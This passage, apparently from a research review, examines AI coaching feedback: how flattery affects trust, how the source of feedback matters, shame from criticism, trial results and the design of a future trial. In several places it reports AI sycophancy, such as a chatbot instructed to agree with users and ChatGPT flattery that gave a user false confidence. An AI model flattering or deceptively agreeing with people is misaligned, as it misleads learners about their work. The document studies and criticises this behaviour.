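
In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) found that flattery can also lower trust. In their study, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. Its manner was either complimentary or neutral, and it either kept presenting both sides or shifted to the user's opinion. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed from 1 to 7.

| Manner | Kept presenting both sides | Came round to the user's view |
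|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

The chatbot seemed least authentic when it both praised people and agreed with them, and people who found it less authentic also tended to trust it less. One participant compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. The effect is fairly small, and people barely noticed the difference in manner that was meant to cause it, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral one 4.81.

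If the pattern is real, it favors coaches that are friendly but keep their own view. Some participants liked this combination, including one who said the chatbot "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints".

More worryingly, the neutral chatbot seemed more authentic to people when it agreed with them. One man thought it had agreed with him because "I was making good points", although it had been instructed to side with him whatever he said. Users' suspicion is therefore a poor defence against sycophancy. It protects them from gushing praise, but a student may never suspect a coach that calmly says "That answer meets the standard" when it doesn't.

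Some people later find out that they were flattered. A student might find out when a real interviewer asks how the story ended. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed discussions about ChatGPT's flattery. The flattery had left one user "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed, and people who discovered that their confidence rested on flattery lost motivation and doubted their work. But only about 1.3% of the discussions reported a loss of trust, while about 10% were positive about the flattery or related behaviour.

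### The same feedback from a person or a machine

Some learners discount praise because it comes from a machine. In an older study of essay feedback by Lipnevich and Smith, some students who thought a computer had written their comments ignored the praise because they believed the computer was programmed to say the same thing to everybody. To find out how much the source matters, researchers have to keep the feedback the same and change only who people think wrote it.

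In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, with 801 people, participants who thought a reply came from a person rated its writer 1.09 points higher for integrity and 0.56 points higher for competence than those who thought it came from an AI. But endorsement influenced participants' judgements just as much when they thought it came from an AI, so they relied on the AI despite trusting it less.

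In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (April 2026) studied what learners do with feedback. They had 148 people learn to make pictures with code, and Claude Sonnet 4 commented on their work at four points. Some knew the comments came from an AI and received them after either five seconds or a minute. Others waited a minute for comments that supposedly came from a human teaching assistant.

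Those who believed in the assistant spent about 28% longer on each part than those who waited the same time for AI comments. This result (p = .013) misses the stricter threshold of .01 that the researchers had set to account for multiple tests. The comparison also excludes the 23 of 50 people who didn't believe in the assistant. Those 23 did worse than people who knew they were dealing with an AI, writing shorter and simpler programs, and 26% of them said they had skimmed the feedback.

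Participants were not randomly assigned to disbelieve the story, so those who saw through it may have differed in other ways, such as being less interested in the task. Even so, a developer who tells students that "our coaching team" has reviewed an answer, when only software has, is lying to them and taking a considerable risk for an uncertain benefit.

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, November 2026), 27 computer science students had two tutoring sessions by text chat, one supposedly with a person and one supposedly with an AI. The same researcher played both tutors. Students' sense of competence was the same either way. They felt somewhat more connected to the "human" tutor, with a median score of 19 out of 24 compared with 16 for the "AI", but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

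In interviews, 11 students questioned whether an AI could really care about or connect with them. One objected to the "AI" tutor typing "haha", saying, "I know you're not actually laughing". Others found its compliments encouraging, and one said they helped despite a lack of confidence at the start. So a coach can still offer encouragement even though some people distrust it, but jokes and claims to have feelings seem to add little.

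People may still use feedback when they dislike its source. In *AI, Expert or Peer?*, Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) gave each of 273 trainee teachers one of 30 comments on a flawed learning goal and asked them to guess whether an expert, a fellow student or an AI had written it. They recognised the AI's comments 36% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing at random. Those who thought an AI comment came from a fellow student rated its usefulness 1.2 points higher (out of 10) than those who guessed correctly.

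The trainees then rewrote the learning goal. They used more of the suggestions when the feedback's instructional quality was higher, but neither its source nor their opinion of it predicted how many they used. They rated feedback as fairer and more useful when its tone was more positive or its instructional quality was higher. The analysis included only 160 people, and they were correcting somebody else's sentence, which is easier to do calmly than correcting one's own. Still, it suggests that developers who want learners to act on corrections should put more effort into the content of the corrections than into making the coach likeable.

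### Is criticism from a machine less shaming?

Some evidence supports the common claim that it is easier to make mistakes in front of a machine. MIT Sloan's *Ideas Made to Matter* describes an experiment in which researchers asked 965 people to imagine a problem such as heavy credit card debt. Most preferred to explain it to a human adviser, unless the cause was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. In Vu and colleagues' study, five students felt more pressure with the tutor they thought was human. One said that with an AI, "I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge."

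*The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on criticism at work, with 772 people in China and the United States. Criticism from a manager caused more shame than criticism from an AI. But criticism from an AI did more damage to people's belief that they could do the job, especially if they thought they knew a lot about AI. Either reaction could make people withdraw from their work. The researchers suggest that people find an AI's criticism harder to dismiss than a manager's because they see it as objective.

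Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Shame or Anger?*, also found more shame after a manager's criticism, but more anger after an AI's. They argue that an automated assessment seems unfair when people can't see how it works, and when it ignores their circumstances and gives them no chance to reply. Their experiment used written scenarios about other employees, so it shows how people expect such criticism to feel. Both studies also concern judgements of job performance, whereas a student practising alone has less to lose and can try again straight away.

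Morris and Maes's results cast some doubt on the idea that people feel less judged by an AI. Their learners felt equally judged whether they thought the feedback came from a person or an AI. Perhaps close attention to someone's work feels like judgement whoever gives it, or perhaps beginners making pictures weren't very worried about being judged.

When a learner is criticised, the people nearby may matter as much as the critic. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) tested a robot tutor that changed how it delivered criticism when a bystander was present. Evidence that this reduced learners' embarrassment was inconclusive (p = .130), perhaps partly because the bystander could still watch them perform. Some learners also found the criticism rude. A student who practises in a shared bedroom may need headphones and a text-only option more than gentler wording.

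Criticism can also lower people's confidence, even when it is worded kindly. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) found that people felt more able to revise their writing when critical comments came with an AI-written positive summary, but their confidence as writers fell whether or not they received one. A temporary drop may be part of learning that one's work has a problem. It becomes harmful if the criticism never stops. One novice counsellor in the CARE trial was upset that the AI "kept saying the same thing". If a correction has failed twice, the coach should try a different explanation or an easier exercise.

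### Why companies may still choose flattery

Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement made people 13% more willing to return. They argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, and that training models for immediate satisfaction has probably made it worse. A company that sells a coaching app usually wants people to come back, so this effect would give it a financial reason to keep the endorsement. OpenAI similarly admitted that a focus on short-term satisfaction had made the model's replies insincere in the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

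But companies may gain little by adding more flattery. In Naveed and Fain's study, neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model for respect, satisfaction or trust. Today's models may already be agreeable enough to get most of the approval that flattery can bring. If so, companies will mainly be tempted to keep the existing flattery, because removing it could lower their ratings before anyone notices that users are doing better in interviews.

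Who pays for the coach also matters. A student choosing between two free apps will probably judge them by how a session feels. A university careers service can ask the companies behind both apps whether students improve, and refuse to base its purchase on user ratings.

### Criticising without losing trust

No experiment has tested a complete set of rules for keeping trust while criticising. The following advice is based partly on the results above and partly on judgement.

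A coach should say at the start that criticism will come, so that the student doesn't take the first correction as a sign that the coach has turned against them. It might say:

> After each answer, I'll tell you the most important thing to fix. If I don't find anything important, I'll say so. I'm an AI and I sometimes misjudge answers, so tell me if you think I've got one wrong.

If the coach keeps its promise to say when an answer needs no fixing, its approval has some value. The statement also avoids implying that a person is listening.

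In the five-step routine for corrections, the coach already quotes the student's words and names a standard. Showing this evidence also addresses the complaint that automated judgements are opaque and helps students trust the coach to the right degree.

The coach should also say when a criticism is only a guess. If an AI's criticism hurts people's confidence because it seems objective, as Li and colleagues suggest, presenting a guess as a fact does needless harm. But if the coach adds "I could be wrong" to every comment, the student can't tell which ones to doubt.

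When a student disagrees, the coach should check the answer again and change its mind only if there is a reason to. Vu and colleagues' students usually excused a tutor's mistakes, especially when the tutor admitted and corrected them. If the student did mention the ending, the coach can say:

> You're right, I missed that you said you both handed the project in on time. The ending is there, so let's work on the length instead.

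If the student says only "I thought the ending was clear", the coach should reread the ending and quote its last sentence. Backing down would please the student but leave the story unfinished.

Developers shouldn't train a coach to raise its satisfaction ratings, or choose between two versions mainly by their ratings. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise, and Jacobsen and colleagues' trainees used good suggestions whether or not they rated the feedback highly. Low ratings are still worth investigating. Developers can read the conversations behind them to see whether the criticism was wrong, rude or simply unwelcome. They should fix comments that were wrong or rude, and keep those that were accurate and polite.

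## Testing whether skill improves and safety holds

Feedback can be accurate and polite without helping anyone learn. A few randomised trials of coaching in conversation skills have scored what learners did afterwards. They give fairly good evidence that AI feedback can change how people talk to a simulated partner within the hour. They do not establish whether the coach's warmth matters or whether any of the gain remains a week later.

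### Practice with and without feedback

The CARE trial (*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*) compared practice with and without AI feedback among 94 novice counsellors. Everyone had a ten-minute text chat with one simulated patient, practised with another for 20 minutes, and finished with a ten-minute chat with a third. Software classified every message. The table shows how the share of messages showing each behaviour changed from the first chat to the last, in percentage points.

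| Behaviour | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15 (p = .001) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 (p = .323) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 (p = .296) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 (p = .910) |

Practice alone may not have made anyone less empathic. The third patient was less forthcoming about feelings than the earlier ones, which gave people less to respond to. The simulated patients also resisted advice but didn't react differently when novices showed empathy, so novices had a reason to stop giving bad advice but no sign that empathy was working. But both groups met the same patients in the same order, so the 15-point difference between them is good evidence that feedback helped with empathy.

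The evidence that feedback improved reflections and questions is weaker. Both improved significantly among people who received feedback and not among those who didn't, but the two groups' changes didn't differ significantly, and only that comparison shows what feedback added. The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. With about 47 people per group, an ordinary comparison needs a difference of about 0.58 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The differences for reflections and questions were about 0.2.

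In *Using LLMs To Improve Workplace Social Skills* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), lead researcher Ryan Louie explains the results by saying that practice builds confidence and feedback builds competence. People who practised without feedback became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings, by 0.36 points on an eight-point scale, but their empathy scores fell. Afterwards, 48% of them reported using suggestions successfully, compared with 14% of those who had received feedback. The article also reports that feedback increased empathy, but that increase could easily be due to chance (p = .117). The evidence is stronger that people who received feedback avoided the decline in empathy.

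The scoring also has a weakness, because the researchers trained the classifiers mainly on the same expert-annotated conversations as the feedback model. A novice who picked up the feedback's style would therefore tend to score well, whether or not a real client would notice any difference.

### Better scores after a few minutes of coaching

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, ran a trial about ten times as large. In their role-play, Lend an Ear, 968 American adults each had three four-minute text chats with a simulated person in trouble, such as someone who had lost a job or a parent. Between chats, one group received nothing and another watched two videos by a communication expert, totaling 90 seconds. A third group read about 120 words of feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions. The last group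 had both the videos and the coach.

GPT-4o scored the chats for three good habits (encouraging the other person to say more, validating their feelings and showing understanding) and three bad ones (giving unwanted advice, talking about oneself and dismissing feelings). The overall score is the good habits minus the bad.

| Group | Average gain (standard deviations) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
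|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 | 26.3% | 0.4% |

"Reliably" means that a person's score changed by more than it ordinarily varies from one chat to the next. One four-minute chat is a rough measure of skill, so a person has to improve a lot to pass this test, and some who failed it had probably learned something. The average gain also looks larger in the table than it might, because the table uses a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Scores in the first chats had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, which would make the coach's gain about 0.7 standard deviations.

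The videos reduced unwanted advice by 0.56 standard deviations, about as much as the coach did (0.57). A developer whose learners share one simple bad habit might try a short video before building a coach.

People had little idea how well they had done. In 87% of cases they reported showing understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while GPT-4o judged that 9% had done so effectively. Harsh grading by GPT-4o could explain that gap, but not why people who rated themselves highly scored hardly any better than people who didn't. Self-ratings accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores on any of the three qualities compared. A personality questionnaire about empathy predicted the scores no better.

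The main reason for doubt is that the same model coached and scored the learners, using the same account of good communication, so learners may have discovered what GPT-4o scores highly. Kumar and colleagues checked this by showing 150 other people pairs of chats and asking which chat would make someone feel more heard. People chose the chat GPT-4o had scored higher 73% of the time when the scores differed by five points, but only 51% of the time, about chance, when they differed by one.

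The researchers estimate that an observer would prefer a coached person's later chat about two-thirds of the time. That seems too high, because the curve they fitted to people's choices reaches 65% only at a five-point difference and gives about 58% at the coach's 2.9 points. Outsiders could probably notice the improvement, but not every time. People weren't just reciting the coach's phrases, since only 1.3% of later chats in the coached group contained a full sentence the coach had recommended.

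### A handbook that made people feel readier

The AI coach did less well when compared with a handbook. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) had 267 people prepare to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off. Trucey, an AI coach that gives advice in stages and then plays the boss, was used by 134 people, and ChatGPT by 66. The other 67 read a handbook of about 1,500 words that drew on the same negotiation theory and included scripts and checklists.

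Handbook readers gained 0.26 points on a questionnaire about psychological empowerment, which includes feeling competent and having some control at work. Each AI group gained 0.04. The handbook's advantage over Trucey was 0.40 standard deviations, and readers also found it easier to use (80 out of 100, compared with 74). In interviews, people liked being able to skim and reread the handbook, whereas the AI's advice came in fragments, but some valued using Trucey to rehearse an uncomfortable conversation.

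Fear of negotiating fell by 0.19 points with Trucey and 0.10 with the handbook, but rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. The difference between Trucey and the handbook is negligible, and there is weak evidence of a difference between Trucey and ChatGPT (t = −1.8, p ≈ .07, two-sided).

Participants in the experiment didn't negotiate with a real person, and nobody scored their rehearsals. The experiment measured only feelings, and the other two trials show how little feelings can reveal about skill. The handbook might have made people confident but bad at negotiating, and Trucey might have taught something that the questionnaires missed. Even so, more developers should compare their tools with a page of good advice, which costs almost nothing.

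Trucey's language was also less empathic than ChatGPT's, according to an automated classifier, but its users ended up less afraid. This comparison can't show how warmth affects fear, because Trucey also wrote much shorter messages, followed a theory of negotiation and offered a rehearsal in which it played a difficult boss.

*Not My Truce* sorts the same 267 people into three personality groups: "resilient" (outgoing, organised and calm), "overcontrolled" (reserved and less open to new things) and "undercontrolled" (anxious, less agreeable and less organised). Resilient people gained significantly more empowerment from the handbook than from Trucey. Overcontrolled people gained more confidence in their work from Trucey than from ordinary AI chat. Undercontrolled people showed no significant differences between the three kinds of help.

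Assigning coaches by personality on this basis would be premature. The handbook raised empowerment by 0.29 points among resilient people, 0.25 among undercontrolled people and 0.43 among overcontrolled people. The largest gain was in a group where the comparison wasn't significant, and the supposedly unresponsive undercontrolled group gained nearly as much as the resilient one. With only 67 handbook readers split three ways, chance will decide whether some comparisons reach significance. When the researchers compared the personality groups directly within each kind of help, changes in confidence and empowerment did not differ significantly.

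### AI feedback compared with human feedback

An AI coach can also be compared with human feedback. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, combined 41 studies with a total of 4,813 students. In the 11 articles that compared performance after feedback, students who received AI feedback did 0.25 standard deviations better than those who received feedback from teachers or peers (95% interval −0.11 to 0.60). Students thought slightly less of the AI feedback. Neither difference was statistically significant.

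On average, then, AI feedback is unlikely to be much worse than human feedback. But someone choosing a particular system needs the prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall. It runs from −0.87 to 1.37, so the next system could be far worse or far better than a teacher.

The pooled studies also covered tasks quite different from coaching. Kaliisa and colleagues searched for studies in January 2024, and 33 of the 41 articles dealt with language and writing. Only five used generative AI. Many of the others used rule-based programs to correct grammar, which doesn't involve telling a nervous person that their story didn't work.

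*LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which American college students received either GPT-5 feedback, with slides and optional narration, or fixed comments from educators. The two groups learned about equally, but students found the AI feedback clearer and more motivating, so a developer who had only the ratings would have concluded that the AI taught better.

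### What these trials leave open

None of these trials isolates the effect of warmth on skill. The CARE and Lend an Ear coaches each had only one manner, so their results show what feedback added but not whether a warmer or cooler coach would have taught more. The final test also came within minutes of the coaching, and the conversation partner was still a language model.

The closest evidence on real conversations comes from tutoring. Demszky, Hicke and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning*, studied 1,030 volunteers, most of them high school students, who taught small online groups preparing for the SAT mathematics test. The researchers randomly assigned tutors to receive either automated feedback on recordings of their sessions or no feedback. Feedback led tutors to ask for and build on learners' ideas more often, and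 learners reasoned aloud more. These gains were between 8% and 15%, and a second four-week course showed the same pattern.

But tutors without feedback did 91.5% of the talking, and feedback didn't change that share. In interviews, tutors said they had tried the recommended moves but learners often didn't respond. Simulated partners always reply, so a coach tested only on them could miss this problem. The feedback continued through most of the course, so the trial can't show whether tutors would have kept their new habits without it.

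Gains made with AI help may not last once the help stops. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high school students, in which access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48%. When the students later took an exam without the tutor, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. An interview coach that comments after each answer probably does less of the learner's work than a mathematics tutor does, but the trial still shows that practice scores alone can make a tutor look successful when it isn't.

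Researchers can also test whether learning carries over to something new. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms that tested students on a different topic from the one they had just practised. Students with a supervised AI tutor were 5.5 percentage points more likely to succeed than students with a human tutor, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the advantage is uncertain. Success on a new topic is still a good measure to copy.

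### Four versions of one coach

The missing trial would vary warmth and criticism separately. Researchers would build four versions of an interview coach and assign students to them at random. After the story about the teammate, the versions might reply like this:

| | No criticism | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral manner | "Thank you. Please answer that question again." | "The answer has no ending, so an interviewer can't tell whether your talk worked. Please answer again and finish with the result." |
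| Warm manner | "That sounds like a hard few weeks with your teammate. Have another go whenever you're ready." | "That sounds like a hard few weeks with your teammate. The answer has no ending, so an interviewer can't tell whether your talk worked. Have another go, and finish with the result." |

Every student gets a second try, because if only the criticised students did, they would also get more practice than the others. The warm versions acknowledge feelings but never praise the answer. The neutral versions should be polite, because warmth would look good next to a rude coach even if it had no benefit of its own.

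Both critical versions should get their verdict from the same judging step, which isn't given the instructions about manner. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should run the paired-prompt test to confirm that the warm version points out flaws as often as the neutral one. If it doesn't, the trial would mix up warmth's effect on the model with its effect on the student. Students should also rate the coach's warmth after the first session, so the researchers can check that they noticed the difference.

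Each student would answer two questions from a human interviewer, practise with the coach three times over two weeks, and then answer new questions from an interviewer they had never met. One test would follow the last session and another a month later, with no access to the coach in between. The researchers should announce in advance that they will use the later test to judge whether skill improved, so that they can't pick whichever outcome looks best.

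### Scoring skill, safety and trust

Two recruiters should score every recorded answer without knowing which coach the student had or whether the answer came before or after practice. They should use a rubric written by recruiters, so that the coach isn't preparing students for a test it wrote. A language model can also score the answers, but the recruiters' scores should decide the result because automated scores sometimes differ from those of the people they replace.

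Researchers could measure psychological safety by adapting Edmondson's survey. Students might rate how far they agree with statements such as "If I give a bad answer, this coach will hold it against me" or "I could admit to this coach that I have no example." The adapted questions need a trial run because the originals concern teams. Researchers could also check the answers against students' behaviour. For example, the coach could offer a harder question in each session so that researchers can count how many students take it, or ask about an experience many students won't have had to see who admits to not having had it. Researchers should ask about safety after every session, since a drop that disappears by the third visit matters less than one that grows.

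Measuring trust requires ratings of the coach's competence and integrity, plus a test of whether students rely on the coach when they should. In this test, students could revise somebody else's answer using ten suggestions from their coach, three of them deliberately wrong. Suppose students of one coach accept 90% of the good suggestions and 80% of the bad ones, while students of another accept 80% and 20%. The first group trusts its coach more, but the second group's trust is better calibrated. The test would follow the final interview so that it doesn't affect the skill scores, and the researchers would then tell students that some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

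A harsh coach can appear to teach well because weaker students drop out. Suppose 80 of 100 students would score 60 and the weakest 20 would score 40, for an average of 56. If criticism drives away those 20, the average rises to 60 even though no one has learned anything. Researchers should therefore report how many people left each version of the coach, invite those people to the final interview anyway, and compare everyone by the version they were assigned. Demszky and colleagues compared tutors this way, whether or not the tutors had opened the feedback.

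### How many people it takes

For a comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference researchers want to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false positives to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. To detect a difference of 0.4, a study needs 98 people in each group, or 196 in total.

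The four-version design uses those same 196 people to test both criticism and warmth. Half of them receive criticism and half don't. Each of these groups is split evenly between a warm coach and a neutral one, so each version needs only 49 people.

If criticism helps more when it comes from a warm coach than from a neutral one, statisticians call that an interaction. To measure it, researchers calculate how much criticism helped with each coach and subtract one gain from the other. Each gain comes from only half the participants, and subtracting one uncertain figure from another adds to the uncertainty. Detecting an interaction of 0.4 therefore takes four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of 0.4.

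| Question | Size of difference (standard deviations) | Total people |
|---|---|---|
| Does criticism improve skill? | 0.4 | 196 |
| Does criticism improve skill? | 0.2 | 785 |
| Does criticism help more from a warm coach? | 0.4 | 785 |
| Does criticism help more from a warm coach? | 0.2 | 3,140 |

An interaction of 0.4 would be large, meaning, for example, that criticism raised skill by 0.6 with the warm coach and 0.2 with the neutral one. Even a simple gain of 0.4 may be optimistic. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which draws on 67 earlier meta-analyses, estimates an average benefit of about 0.20 after correcting for studies left unpublished because of disappointing results. The uncorrected figure was about three times as high.

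Scoring each student before the practice starts reduces the number of students the trial needs. If the first and last scores have a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for the first one cuts the required total by a quarter, from 785 to about 590. If a fifth of the students then drop out, the researchers need to recruit about 740. Lend an Ear had more participants, but they spent about 20 minutes online, while this trial needs human interviewers and takes a month. A team that can recruit only 200 students can still learn a good deal about the separate effects of criticism and warmth, but it shouldn't claim to know how they combine.

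### Showing that little was lost

The hope is that criticism does little harm to psychological safety and warmth. An ordinary significance test can't confirm this, which was the problem with the study of eight students and their robot.

A non-inferiority test checks whether the results rule out a loss bigger than a limit the researchers chose beforehand. Suppose they will accept a drop of up to half a point out of seven in the coach's warmth rating when it gives criticism. They calculate the range of losses consistent with the data. If the whole range is below half a point, the critical coach counts as non-inferior on warmth. If the range includes bigger losses, the researchers haven't shown that the drop is acceptable, but that alone doesn't show that the coach is worse.

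With a standard deviation of 0.9 points, this test needs about 40 people per group, assuming that criticism does no harm and allowing a 5% risk of passing a coach that has lost half a point. The estimated loss is then uncertain by about a third of a point either way. A coach with a measured loss of 0.1 would pass, because the true loss is probably no more than about 0.43, but one with a measured loss of 0.3 would fail, because the true loss could be more than 0.6. In an ordinary significance test, the same 0.3 loss would not be significant, and a careless reader might conclude that warmth had not fallen.

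If criticism actually lowers the safety score by 0.2 points, the researchers need about 110 people per group, because the true drop is closer to the limit. A trial large enough to test the interaction would have more than enough people, with nearly 200 in each version.

The limit is a judgement, and there is no special reason to choose half a point. Researchers could first ask students how much less friendly a coach could be before they would stop using it. They should set separate limits for safety and dropout before seeing any results, because almost any loss can seem acceptable to people who have spent a long time building the coach.

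### Reading the results

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Criticism improves later skill about equally with both manners, and the losses of safety and warmth stay within the limits. | Coaches can criticise plainly. Warmth doesn't help or harm learning much, so developers can choose it because people like it. |
| Criticism helps clearly more from the warm coach. | Warmth helps people use criticism, and a coach should have both. |
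| Criticism helps clearly more from the neutral coach. | Kind wording may be hiding the correction. Developers should keep sympathy shorter, or separate it from the feedback. |
| Criticism improves skill, but safety falls past the limit or more people leave. | The trade-off is real for this coach. Different timing or wording is worth testing before removing the criticism. |
| Skill rises straight after practice but not a month later. | Students forgot, or relied on the coach. They may need practice spread over a longer time and help that fades sooner. |
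| Warmth raises confidence and ratings but not skill. | The warm coach is pleasant to use, and its ratings say nothing about whether it teaches. |
| Warmth makes students accept more bad suggestions as well as more good ones. | Students trust the warm coach too much. It should show its evidence and admit when it is guessing. |
| Skill doesn't differ significantly, and the interval still includes a useful gain. | The trial was too small to answer the question. |
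| Skill doesn't differ significantly, and the interval rules out any useful gain. | This coach's criticism isn't worth the discomfort, and its content needs work before its tone does. |
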